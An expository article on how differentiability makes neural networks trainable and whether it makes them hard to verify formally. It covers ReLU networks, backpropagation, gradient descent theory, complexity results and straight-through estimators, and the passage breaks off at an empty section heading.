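# Differentiability in deep learning and the difficulty of formally verifying trained networks

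## What differentiability and formal verification mean

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence. Engineers choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, give a computer examples of the outputs they want, and have the computer adjust the numbers until the formula's outputs come close to the examples. The computer uses derivatives, or slopes, to make these adjustments, so the formula has to be differentiable, meaning that it has derivatives. Formal verification is the branch of computer science in which people prove mathematically that a program or circuit meets a stated requirement on every possible input. Engineers have used such proofs on chip designs and critical software for decades, but the proofs are hard to get for trained neural networks. One tempting explanation is that differentiability, which makes a network trainable, also makes exact proofs about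 it difficult.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another that becomes the next layer's input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a table of numbers A, a list of numbers b and an activation function f. On an input x, the layer computes f(Ax + b), which means it takes several weighted sums of the inputs, adds a constant to each and applies f to the results. The entries of A and b are the weights, though many authors use that word only for A and call b the biases. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network uses only this activation function. Each of its units is on when its weighted sum plus the constant is positive and off otherwise. The activation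 pattern records which units are on for a given input.

The smallest example worth carrying along has two inputs and two units:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

When x1 is the larger input, the first unit contributes x1 − x2 and the second contributes nothing. When x2 is larger, the second unit contributes x2 − x1 and the first contributes nothing. So y is always |x1 − x2|, and the network can be called "the absolute-difference network". If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the network is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ.

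Here a person picked the weights (1, −1, −1 and 1 in the first layer, 1 and 1 in the second), but in practical networks a training loop finds them. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a loop that runs the network on a batch of examples with known answers, computes the loss, a single number for the mismatch between the network's answers and the right ones, and then changes all the weights slightly so that the loss falls. These steps repeat until the loss is low enough. To determine which way to change the weights, the computer uses the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to every weight.

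Suppose the first weight of the absolute-difference network is an unknown w instead of 1, so that the first unit computes ReLU(w·x1 − x2). For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the correct answer is 1 and the network outputs w. If w = 0.5, the squared-error loss is 0.25 and its slope with respect to w is −1. The slope is negative, so w should increase to reduce the loss. Based on the slope, raising w to 0.6 should reduce the loss to about 0.15. The actual loss is 0.16.

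### Five properties of functions

Writers on deep learning use "continuous", "smooth" and "differentiable" almost interchangeably, which causes few problems in training. The differences matter more in verification, because a method that works on functions made of straight pieces may fail on curved ones. Each function in the table has the property named in its row.

| Property | Meaning | Example | What the example lacks |
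|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | No jumps: a small enough change in the input changes the output as little as one likes | √x, for x ≥ 0 | Not Lipschitz: its slope grows without limit near 0 |
| Lipschitz | For some fixed number L, the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input | The absolute value of sin x, with L = 1 | Neither straight pieces nor a slope at its corners |
| Piecewise linear | Continuous, and made of finitely many straight pieces | ReLU(x) | No slope at 0, where the pieces meet |
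| Differentiable | A definite slope at every point | x² sin(1/x), with the value 0 at x = 0 | Not smooth: its slope keeps swinging between about −1 and 1 however close x comes to 0 |
| Smooth | Slopes exist everywhere and themselves vary continuously | tanh x, an S-shaped curve and an older choice of activation function | Straight pieces |

Neither smoothness nor the Lipschitz property implies the other. The function x² is smooth, but it is Lipschitz only on bounded regions because its slope keeps growing. Piecewise linear functions are always Lipschitz but usually have corners, where they are not smooth.

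ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere in their inputs. The absolute-difference network has a crease along the line x1 = x2, where its slope in x1 jumps from −1 to 1. Similar creases appear when the weights vary. This hardly matters for training. By Rademacher's theorem (covered under generalised derivatives in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, Blondel and Roulet, 2024), a Lipschitz function has a derivative everywhere except on a set of zero volume. At a crease, training software uses a conventional value for the derivative.

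### Slopes in the weights and slopes in the inputs

A network is a function of both its weights and its inputs, and it can have useful slopes with respect to one but not the other. For example, the function y = w · step(x), where step(x) is 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, is linear in the weight w, so gradient training works for w, but the function jumps at x = 0. The function y = round(w) · x, where round(w) is the nearest whole number to w, is linear in the input x, but its slope in w is zero wherever it exists, so the gradient gives no direction to move w.

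Training needs slopes with respect to the weights while the examples stay fixed, whereas verification fixes the weights and varies the inputs. The two are easy to confuse. The closing chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* explains that a model must be differentiable so that gradient descent can learn its parameters, then adds that the mapping "from inputs to outputs must be smooth and continuous". The step example shows that the second claim does not follow from the first.

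In a network with many layers, the computer calculates the gradient for the early weights by passing slopes back through the later layers. Each later layer must therefore be differentiable with respect to its own inputs, which are the outputs of the layer before. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the same requirement for an architecture proposed by LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Each of its six modules must supply gradients with respect to its own input and pass them upstream. The only exception is the network's raw input, for which no slope is needed. Language models depend on this exception because their raw input is a sequence of words and word pieces, and a choice between two words has no slope.

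### Specifications, proofs and counterexamples

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) splits it into a precondition, which picks out the inputs, and a postcondition, which picks out the acceptable behaviour. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) writes the problem as a formula: for every input x, if P(x) holds then Q(f(x)) holds, where f is the network, P the precondition and Q the postcondition. An input for which P(x) holds but Q(f(x)) fails is a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to refute the property. Verification is therefore a reachability problem, in which the task is to determine whether any input in a given region leads to an output in a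 forbidden region.

ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, concerns an aircraft collision-avoidance network that takes five measurements, such as distances, angles and speeds, and picks one of five pieces of advice. One specification requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For image classifiers, the usual specification is local robustness, which requires the predicted class to stay the same for every input within a set distance of a given example. This guarantee is weaker because it covers only the neighbourhood of one image. Singh and colleagues explain that people settle for it because properties covering the whole input space are hard even to formulate for images and text. A single pixel, for example, has no clear meaning.

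For the absolute-difference network, it is easy to write a specification that covers the whole region of interest, such as "if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is at most 1.5." The proof has two cases. If x1 is at least x2, then y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If x2 is larger, then y = x2 − x1, which is at most 1 for the same reason. So y never exceeds 1, and the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. The stronger property "at most 0.9" is false, with x1 = 1, x2 = 0 as a counterexample.

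Testing cannot replace formal verification, as two small networks in Bollig's notes illustrate. One has three hidden units and weights of 0, 1 and −1, and a line of algebra proves that it outputs the larger of its two inputs. The other has the same shape but weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig remarks that it is much less clear what it computes. On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), it outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, which are all close to the maximum. But on the input (−5, −5), every hidden unit is off and it outputs 0.07, although the maximum is −5.

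A verifier is a program that searches for proofs or counterexamples. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. A program that tries a million random inputs and then reports "proved" is unsound. A program that treats the two units of the absolute-difference network separately is sound but incomplete. It finds that each unit can reach 1, so it can prove only that their sum is at most 2, and it returns "unknown" for the bound of 1.5. According to Singh and colleagues, the best current verifiers are incomplete in general. Exact answers for ReLU networks are possible in principle, but the problem is NP-complete, so every known method has enormous running times in the worst case.

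### What exactly gets verified

"Verifying a neural network" can mean proving something about the trained network, about the training procedure or about the code that runs both. The trained network is a function with fixed weights. A theorem about the training procedure might show that gradient descent reaches a low loss under certain conditions. A proof about the code might show that a program computes gradients correctly or never crashes.

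None of these guarantees the others. Correct training code can produce a network that has a low loss but misbehaves on inputs outside its training data. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because robustness is a requirement on inputs that are not in the data set. A proof about the trained network may also not hold for the software, because verifiers often treat the network as a formula on exact real numbers, while the running program rounds at every step. Cordeiro and colleagues count this mismatch among the field's unsolved problems, and they would prefer proofs about the actual programs to proofs about idealised descriptions of them.

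The supposed conflict between differentiability and formal verification mainly concerns the trained network, which is the main subject here. Training is relevant because it produces the weights, and code is relevant where it differs from the network's formula or is proposed as a replacement for a network.

### The argument and who holds it

Set out as premises, with the conclusion last, the argument is:

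1. Deep learning succeeds because its models are differentiable in their weights.
2. This requires continuous, numerical models.
3. Nobody can reason exactly about such models at a useful scale.
4. People can reason exactly about discrete or symbolic models.
5. So trainability and verifiability trade off against each other.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, come closest to making the whole argument. They trace the strength of neural networks to their being "differentiable with respect to their parameters", which turns learning into a continuous minimisation, whereas searching through all possible Python programs means searching an exponentially large discrete space. They also think that the insides of language models look "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification", and they want powerful deployed systems to be ordinary code with a machine-checkable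 proof. These claims roughly match premises 1 to 4, but they reject premise 5. They think networks have an advantage in learning an algorithm but not in running it, so once training has found a good one, people can move it into verified code and should expect no loss of performance. They also object to the messiness of networks, which is distinct from differentiability.

The first two premises have support from people who are not arguing about verification. In an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Browning and LeCun write that networks can be trained "precisely because the functions implemented are differentiable", and contrast the continuous functions of calculus with the discrete tokens of symbolic logic. In Communications of the ACM's *Neurosymbolic AI*, LeCun adds that the training algorithm "basically requires all the modules in the system to be differentiable". *Deep Learning with Python*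 draws a similar line between a differentiable function that gradient descent adjusts and a program that a discrete search assembles, but does so to compare how well each generalises to new cases.

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) states the first premise more carefully, saying that the "standard techniques" for training require derivatives. That leaves room for other techniques, and *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) surveys neurosymbolic systems that use them, combining networks with logical rules or programs. It lists as a misconception that the symbolic part must be differentiable. Gradients have to reach the weights of the neural part, but they need not pass through the symbolic reasoning. In abductive learning, for instance, a logic program works out which facts would fit both the observations and the rules, and those facts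 serve as training labels for the network. So premise 2 looks too strong as a claim about whole systems, even if it holds for the part that gradient descent trains.

People more often hope that premise 4 is true than show it. Swarat Chaudhuri of the University of Texas at Austin told Communications of the ACM that he wants a bank transfer to keep its guarantee that money leaving one account always arrives in another, "even if it has neural nets in it", and he looks to symbolic components for such guarantees. In the forum thread *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, one commenter wrote that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic architecture that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. That is only an opinion, but Singh and colleagues recall a relevant theorem, that program verification is undecidable, which means no method can settle every property of every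 program. Premise 4 can therefore be true only of some discrete models, and anyone making the argument needs to specify which.

Premise 3 is the most ambiguous, because at least four different things could make a network hard to reason about. Its inputs vary continuously, so there are infinitely many of them. It may have millions or billions of weights. Unlike the variables in a program that a person wrote, those weights have no names and aren't divided into parts with known functions. And for many tasks nobody can write the specification; the usual example is a mathematical definition of a picture of a dog. Only the first difficulty has much to do with differentiability, and the absolute-difference network suggests that it isn't decisive alone, since two cases were enough to cover infinitely many inputs. Replacing every real number in a large network with a few bits would remove the continuity,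 but the network would still be large and lack both structure and a specification.

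## What the gradient contributes to training

Premise 1 of the argument, that deep learning succeeds because models are differentiable in their weights, is partly right. Calculating how every weight in a differentiable model should change takes little more time than running the model. But this information only holds near the current weights, and for some training problems it doesn't help.

### Backpropagation on the absolute-difference network

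To follow a gradient calculation, it helps to name the six weights of the absolute-difference network and its intermediate results:

z1 = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and h1 = ReLU(z1)

z2 = w3·x1 + w4·x2, and h2 = ReLU(z2)

y = v1·h1 + v2·h2

The starting weights are w1 = 1, w2 = −1, w3 = −1, w4 = 1 and v1 = v2 = 1. Suppose the inputs are 0.8 and 0.3, which might be noisy readings of the bits 1 and 0. The target is 1, the correct XOR output for those bits. The computer first runs the network forwards and stores z1 = 0.5, z2 = −0.5, h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0 and y = 0.5. The loss, half the squared error, is ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125.

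It then works backwards from the loss:

1. The slope of the loss in y is y − 1 = −0.5.
2. Since y = v1·h1 + v2·h2, the slope in v1 is −0.5 × h1 = −0.25 and the slope in v2 is −0.5 × h2 = 0. The slopes in h1 and h2 are −0.5 × v1 and −0.5 × v2, which are both −0.5.
3. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The slope in z1 is therefore −0.5, and the slope in z2 is 0.
4. Multiplying by the inputs gives −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4 for w1 and −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 for w2. For w3 and w4 the result is 0.

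Gradient descent then subtracts the step size times the derivative from each weight.

| Weight | Value | Derivative of the loss | Value after a step of size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | −0.4 | 1.04 |
| w2 | −1 | −0.15 | −0.985 |
| w3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| w4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| v1 | 1 | −0.25 | 1.025 |
| v2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the new weights, z1 is 0.5365, the output is about 0.55 and the loss is about 0.101.

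The second unit was off, so this example gave no information about its weights. An example with x2 larger than x1 would switch it on, but if no training example does, its weights never change. The whole network can get stuck in the same way. If all four first-layer weights are −1, both units are off for every pair of positive inputs. The output and every derivative are then always 0, so training never changes the weights, even though a good set of six weights exists.

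The general procedure is reverse-mode automatic differentiation, called backpropagation in neural networks. It computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each intermediate quantity x. For each later quantity y that uses x directly, it multiplies the derivative of the loss with respect to y by the derivative of y with respect to x, then adds up the products.

### The cheap gradient principle

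A more obvious way to estimate the same derivatives is the method of finite differences, in which you change one weight slightly, rerun the network, measure how much the loss changed, and repeat for every weight. With n weights this takes n + 1 evaluations, or seven for the example. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Look Inside the Black Box* that the results are also inexact, because small changes increase the rounding error and large ones increase the approximation error.

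The backward pass avoids nearly all of this work. In the example, the forward pass takes six multiplications and the backward pass takes eight, one for each weight's derivative and two to carry the slope back to h1 and h2. The proportions stay similar in a larger network of this kind, where each weight requires one multiplication in the forward pass and at most two in the backward pass.

By the cheap gradient principle, if a program computes a function in T elementary operations, a computer can find the function's value and all its derivatives in at most C·T operations. The constant C depends on which elementary operations the program may use, but not on the number of inputs or the program's structure. For example, multiplying 1,000 numbers together takes 999 multiplications. The product has 1,000 derivatives, each the product of the other 999 numbers. Computing them separately would take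 almost a million multiplications, while a backward pass takes about 2,000.

Several people found versions of the principle independently. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces it to Philip Wolfe and Andreas Griewank in the 1980s. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a precise version for polynomials in 1983. As Blondel and Roulet state it, the smallest arithmetic circuit for the gradient is at most five times the size of the smallest circuit for the polynomial. Some authors quote a constant of 3 instead, but Gasnikov and colleagues explain that this figure leaves out additions and multiplications by constants. They also credit a 1984 result by Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky. A similar guarantee holds for networks with ReLUs, because *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) shows that even for programs with kinks, backpropagation takes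 at most a constant multiple of the computation needed to run the program.

Training a network with a billion weights is practical with backpropagation but not with finite differences. Finite differences require 1,000,000,001 evaluations of the network for one gradient, which would take almost 32 years at one second per evaluation. If backpropagation takes five times as long as one evaluation, it computes the same gradient in five seconds. A training run of 100,000 steps would then take about six days with backpropagation and about three million years with finite differences.

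The backward pass requires memory because it uses the values of h1, h2 and their counterparts in every layer. The computer has to store all these values during the forward pass or recompute some of them later. Gasnikov and colleagues call this memory requirement the bottleneck in training large networks.

Only first derivatives take this little computation. The table of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change, has n² entries, or 10¹⁸ for a billion weights, and computing it takes on the order of n evaluations. This is one reason people train large networks with slopes and make little direct use of curvature.

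This supports premise 1 fairly well. A search that only scores candidates gets one number from each evaluation, whether the candidates are programs or lists of weights. Backpropagation takes a few times as much computation and returns one number for each of the network's n weights. Methods such as evolution strategies can estimate a useful direction from far fewer than n + 1 scores, but the estimate is noisy.

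### The descent lemma

A derivative describes infinitely small changes, but training takes steps of finite size. For example, the loss |w| has slope 1 at w = 0.03. A step of size 0.1 moves w to −0.07, and the loss rises from 0.03 to 0.07. A smaller step size would work here but fail closer to zero, so no fixed step size lowers this loss from every nonzero w.

Smoothness removes this problem if it comes with a limit on how fast the slopes change. Suppose that for some number L, the gradient ∇f never changes by more than L times the distance moved. (This is stronger than smoothness alone, which sets no such limit.) Then the function stays below a parabola that touches it at the current weights:

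f(w + s) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)·s + (L/2)‖s‖²

Here s is the step, and ‖s‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Putting in the gradient step s = −η∇f(w), where η is the step size, shows that the loss falls by at least η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(w)‖². If η is at most 1/L, the bracket is at least ½, which gives the descent lemma:

f(w − η∇f(w)) ≤ f(w) − (η/2)‖∇f(w)‖²

In the worked example, the squared derivatives add up to 0.245, so the lemma guarantees that the loss falls by at least 0.012. It actually fell by 0.024. η easily satisfies the lemma's condition because the largest curvature at the starting weights is only 0.73.

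The lemma doesn't require the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped, with no local minimum worse than the global one). *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) stresses this because deep learning losses usually aren't convex. Since the loss can't fall below zero, adding up the guaranteed decreases over many steps shows that the gradient must tend to zero. The lemma therefore guarantees only that, under its assumptions, gradient descent approaches the condition for a flat spot, which could be a good minimum, a bad one, or a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The network with all its units off starts at a flat spot.

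Real networks also often break the lemma's assumption. ReLUs put kinks in the loss, and even some functions without kinks have no finite L. For example, the slope of eʷ changes ever faster as w grows. Gasnikov and colleagues describe a weaker condition that covers this function by allowing the curvature to grow with the size of the gradient. It leads to shorter steps where the gradient is large, much like gradient clipping, a common way to keep training stable. They warn that applying this condition to language model training is a practical interpretation, not a theorem. *Generalized Convexity and Smoothness via Conjugate Duality* (2026) proposes a broader replacement for both convexity and smoothness, on the grounds that the losses of deep networks routinely violate the classical versions.

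### Finding the best weights

Almost certainly, no algorithm can always find the best weights with a reasonable amount of computation. The yes-or-no version of the training problem is to decide, for a given network shape and data set, whether any weights bring the total loss down to a given threshold. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) proved that this is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers.

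Problems that reduce efficiently to such systems form the class ∃ℝ, named after the existential theory of the reals. ∃ℝ contains NP, the problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow write in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) that nobody has ruled out that the two classes are equal, though most researchers think it unlikely. If they differ, training is harder than the NP-complete problems that industrial solvers often handle well.

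Abrahamsen and colleagues chose network shapes that were especially hard to train, which limits how far their proof applies to ordinary practice. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removes that limitation by showing that the problem is still ∃ℝ-complete for fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and only two inputs and two outputs. With a single output, it is only NP-complete. The paper also shows that some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights.

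Abrahamsen and colleagues think their result helps to explain why people train networks with backpropagation instead of the solvers that work for discrete problems. They also take it as a sign that networks can model richer things than any discrete structure can. This second suggestion seems weak, because the theorem concerns exact real weights and, as they note, practical software computes with 32 bits or as few as 8. If every weight is an 8-bit number, a computer can quickly check a proposed list of weights, so the problem is in NP.

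Both results also concern finding the exact optimum in the worst case, whereas engineers accept any weights that perform well enough. The hard cases require enough data relative to the size of the network. Bertschinger and colleagues point out that if there are more hidden units than training examples, and no two examples contradict each other, some choice of weights fits the data exactly. Many modern networks have far more weights than training examples, so they differ greatly from the constructions in these proofs.

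### Parities

For some functions, the gradient contains almost no information about what the network should learn. The standard example is parity, where the label records whether a secret subset of d input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the subset has two bits, this is XOR, which the absolute-difference network computes with two hidden units.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on random parities of d bits. Each network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, more than enough to represent any such parity. Training got harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

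Their explanation takes only a few lines for the squared loss. Let p(x) be the network's output and h(x) the correct label, written as 1 or −1. The derivative of the loss with respect to a weight w is the average over all inputs of

(p(x) − h(x)) · ∂p(x)/∂w

The label h(x) affects the gradient only through the average of h(x)·∂p(x)/∂w, which measures how strongly the label correlates with the network's slope, ∂p(x)/∂w. There are 2ᵈ possible parities, and any two of them agree on exactly half the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The slope can't correlate strongly with many of them, because the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most its average square. If that average square is at most G², the part of the gradient that depends on the secret subset has a square of at most G²/2ᵈ, averaged over the possible parities.

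For d = 30 there are more than a billion parities, and the informative part of the gradient is typically at most G/32,768 in size. Random variation between batches of b examples is around G/√b, so the informative part would be distinguishable from this variation only in batches of about a billion examples.

The bound holds for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network wouldn't help. A suitable network can learn the parity if the subset is known in advance, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, so the difficulty isn't in the function itself. Ordinary algebra, a discrete method, can find an unknown subset in moments, which gradient descent can't do in practice. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and slightly more than d examples are usually enough to solve for the subset.

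### Batch size and precision

It would be easy to conclude that gradient descent can never learn parities, but the theorem doesn't go that far. It concerns the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, and real training uses small batches. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, showed that with small enough batches and a carefully built starting network, stochastic gradient descent does learn parities in polynomial time. (Stochastic gradient descent is gradient descent on a fresh random batch at each step.)

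Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when this is possible. They compared gradient descent with two idealised kinds of learner. A sample-based learner sees individual examples and can run any computation on them, including algebra. A statistical-query learner can only request averages over the data, such as how often the third bit equals the label, and every answer may be off by a small error. Only the sample-based learner can learn parities efficiently.

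In their model, each step uses a batch of b fresh examples and rounds every derivative to a multiple of ρ, so a smaller ρ means finer precision. With n input bits, the results are:

| Condition | What gradient descent can learn |
|---|---|
| bρ < 1/8 | Anything that a sample-based learner can |
| bρ² grows faster than log n | Only what a statistical-query learner can |
| Batch sizes between these limits | At least what a statistical-query learner can; the exact power is unknown |

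The second result assumes that the model's size and the number of steps grow only polynomially with n. For eight-bit precision, ρ is 1/256, so the first condition covers batches of fewer than 32 examples and the second covers batches far larger than 65,536 × log n.

The first limit follows from counting. Suppose a derivative equals the fraction of examples in the batch that have some property. That fraction is a multiple of 1/b, so if the rounding error is less than 1/(2b), one can recover the exact count. The procedure in the proof uses exact counts to read out one example bit by bit, narrowing down the batch until a single example matches. With a very large batch and coarse rounding, the exact count can't be recovered. The random differences between batches are then smaller than the rounding error, so each derivative gives only an approximate average over the population, which is what a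 statistical query returns.

If every step uses the same full training set of m examples and ρ is below 1/(8m), gradient descent can again imitate any sample-based learner that uses m examples.

Abbe and colleagues say that this result doesn't explain deep learning. Their proof starts from the learning algorithm that the network is supposed to imitate and builds that algorithm into the initial weights. Most of the network is then a fixed circuit that computes the next query. Its units sit on flat parts of a specially designed activation function, so their weights don't change. At each step, the circuit gives only selected weights nonzero derivatives, and the update stores the query's answer in those weights, so gradient descent serves as a way of writing to memory.

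Ordinary networks start from random weights that encode no algorithm. The theorem also does not mean that one network can learn everything, which would contradict standard assumptions in cryptography. Some differentiable models can learn anything that is efficiently learnable, while others fail on parities of 30 bits. For premise 1, this means that what a model can learn depends not only on differentiability in the weights but also on the starting weights, the data and the precision of the arithmetic.

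### Why descent works in large networks

The clearest proved explanation applies to very wide networks. Close to the starting weights, a network's output is approximately its initial output plus, for each weight, the slope times the change in that weight. In a wide network with the usual random starting weights, many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, so the weights hardly need to move and the approximation stays accurate throughout training. The model is then effectively linear in its weights. A squared loss on a linear model is convex, so descent can't get trapped.

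The neural tangent kernel is a table of how similarly the weights affect a network's outputs for different inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a theorem that a sufficiently wide network reaches zero training error if this kernel is well conditioned at the start and remains stable during training. Roughly, the kernel is well conditioned if the network can adjust its answer to each example without having to change its answers to the others in a fixed proportion.

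But useful networks don't seem to work this way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call this regime "lazy" because the hidden layers barely change. They trained a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. The loss fell but the weights hardly moved when they multiplied the output by 30. The weights grew and clustered around the directions used by the three-unit network when they multiplied it by 0.1. This second kind of training, in which the hidden layers learn features of the data, has exact solutions only in special cases. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) makes the same criticism of the kernel results and notes that, for non-convex losses, classical theory guarantees only that training reaches a point where the gradient is zero.

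*Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025) gives a proof for more kinds of network. It shows that the training loss almost always shrinks exponentially under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Actual training takes finite steps, and this difference matters.

A popular informal explanation is that bad local minima are rare when there are many weights. At a local minimum, the loss must curve upwards in every direction, and at least one of a billion directions seems likely to lead down. Flat spots with high loss would then mostly be saddle points, which gradient descent tends to leave. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) presents the rarity of bad minima as something people believe, and it is still a conjecture for networks in general. The claim that gradient descent avoids saddle points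 has firmer support, and *Mathematics of Data Science* cites results that establish it under certain conditions.

Gradient descent with finite steps can train a network successfully even when some steps are too large to be stable. On the simple loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, each step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so if S is greater than 2/η, x changes sign and grows at every step. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier trained with η = 0.01, so that 2/η is 200. The sharpness, meaning the largest curvature in any direction, rose past 200 at about step 2,900. The weights began to swing back and forth and the loss went up, as expected from the simple loss. But then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings died down. The cycle repeated for the rest of training while the loss fell over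 the long run.

This behaviour is called the edge of stability. The descent lemma can't explain it, because under the lemma the loss would fall at every step. Cohen and colleagues explain it by how the curvature changes. When the weights swing across a steep valley, the average slope pushes them towards places where the valley is wider. Their equations for the averaged path accurately predict the course of training on several practical kinds of network, but they derived those equations informally and only for training on the full data set at every step. Why the sharpness rises in the first place remains unexplained.

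Simon and colleagues are optimistic that results like these will grow into a proper theory. Much of the work draws on the idea that practical networks behave like noisy approximations of infinitely large ones, though they acknowledge that nobody has made this precise or proved it. They also expect the theory to focus more on accurate predictions of average behaviour than on rigorous worst-case bounds.

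## Training models that have no useful derivative

People train models whose derivatives are wrong, zero or missing, usually by calculating the slopes of a different, continuous function that resembles the model closely enough. If training required differentiable models, as premises 1 and 2 of the argument hold, nobody should be able to train such models.

### Kinks

Training software usually sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 at its kink. This convention can give a wrong derivative even for a function that has no kink. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. But with both ReLU slopes set to 0 at x = 0, the chain rule gives a derivative of 0 there.

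Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) use this example to raise a more general worry in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*. Earlier theorems showed that such errors occur only on a set of zero volume. However, the numbers a computer can store also form a set of zero volume, so the theorems allow the derivative to be wrong at every set of weights a computer can use. Lee and colleagues construct a program for which this happens.

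The program is contrived, and ordinary networks behave much better. Lee and colleagues prove that if every unit has its own bias, a constant added to its weighted sum, the software returns the correct derivative wherever one exists. They also prove an upper bound on how often none exists. With all the other weights fixed, at most one value of a unit's bias puts that unit exactly at its kink. If each weight can take M values, at most 1/M of all weight settings therefore put a given unit at its kink, and at most n/M put any of n ReLUs there. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so for a network with a million ReLUs and one fixed input, the derivative does not exist at no more than about one weight setting in 4,300.

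Even at those settings, the software's answer makes sense because it is the limit of true derivatives at nearby weights. With biases, the example becomes ReLU(x + b1) − ReLU(−x + b2). If b1 and b2 are slightly negative, both units output 0 near x = 0, so the true slope there is 0.

The guarantee is weaker at low precision. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so for a million ReLUs the bound n/M is greater than 1 and therefore useless. The theorems also assume that the software calculates derivatives without rounding. Lee and colleagues discuss experiments by Bertoin and colleagues, who estimated how many weight settings give a different derivative when the slope at the kink is 1 instead of 0. With 64-bit arithmetic they found none. With 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic the share was often large and sometimes reached 100%. Since engineers routinely train networks at these precisions, training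 seems to work despite some wrong slopes.

### Step functions

A binarised network, whose weights or activations take only two values such as −1 and 1, poses a harder problem. For example, it might use b = sign(w), which is −1 for negative w and 1 otherwise. As with round(w) · x earlier, the slope in w is 0 wherever it exists. Backpropagation multiplies slopes, so the computed gradient is 0 for every parameter that affects the loss only through b.

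Networks with binary weights or activations are usually trained with the straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the binary value b, but the backward pass treats the sign function as having slope 1. During training, the software stores the real number w behind each binary weight and updates it as usual. After training, the network uses only the signs of these numbers. For binary activations, a common version uses slope 1 when the unit's weighted sum lies between −1 and 1, and slope 0 otherwise.

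A false slope can help because it lets updates that are each too small to flip a binary weight add up until the weight flips. Suppose the weight b is the sign of a stored number w, and the loss is (b − 2)². The slope of this loss in b is −6 at b = −1 and −2 at b = 1, so the estimator increases w in both cases. If w starts at −0.27 and the step size is 0.01, each step adds 0.06 until b flips. The loss stays at 9 for four steps. On the fifth, w reaches 0.03, b flips to 1 and the loss drops to 1.

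If the best real value lies between −1 and 1, the binary weight b keeps switching between 1 and −1. With the loss (b − 0.3)², the slope is 1.4 at b = 1 and −2.6 at b = −1, so w falls while b is 1 and rises while b is −1. The upward steps are larger, so fewer of them balance the downward steps, and b spends about 65% of the time at 1 and 35% at −1. Its average is therefore 0.3, the best real value. It also spends more time at the better of its two values, 1, where the loss is 0.49 rather than 1.69.

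But it's easy to make the straight-through estimator fail. The loss 1 + 2b − b³ has slope −1 at both b = −1 and b = 1, so w keeps rising and b ends up at 1, where the loss is 2, even though the loss at b = −1 is 0. The estimator works when the slope of the continuous function at the binary values predicts fairly well how the loss changes when the weight flips. The slope does this for squared errors of a single weight, but the weights in a large network interact, so these small examples don't guarantee that the estimator will work there.

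### Choosing among logic gates

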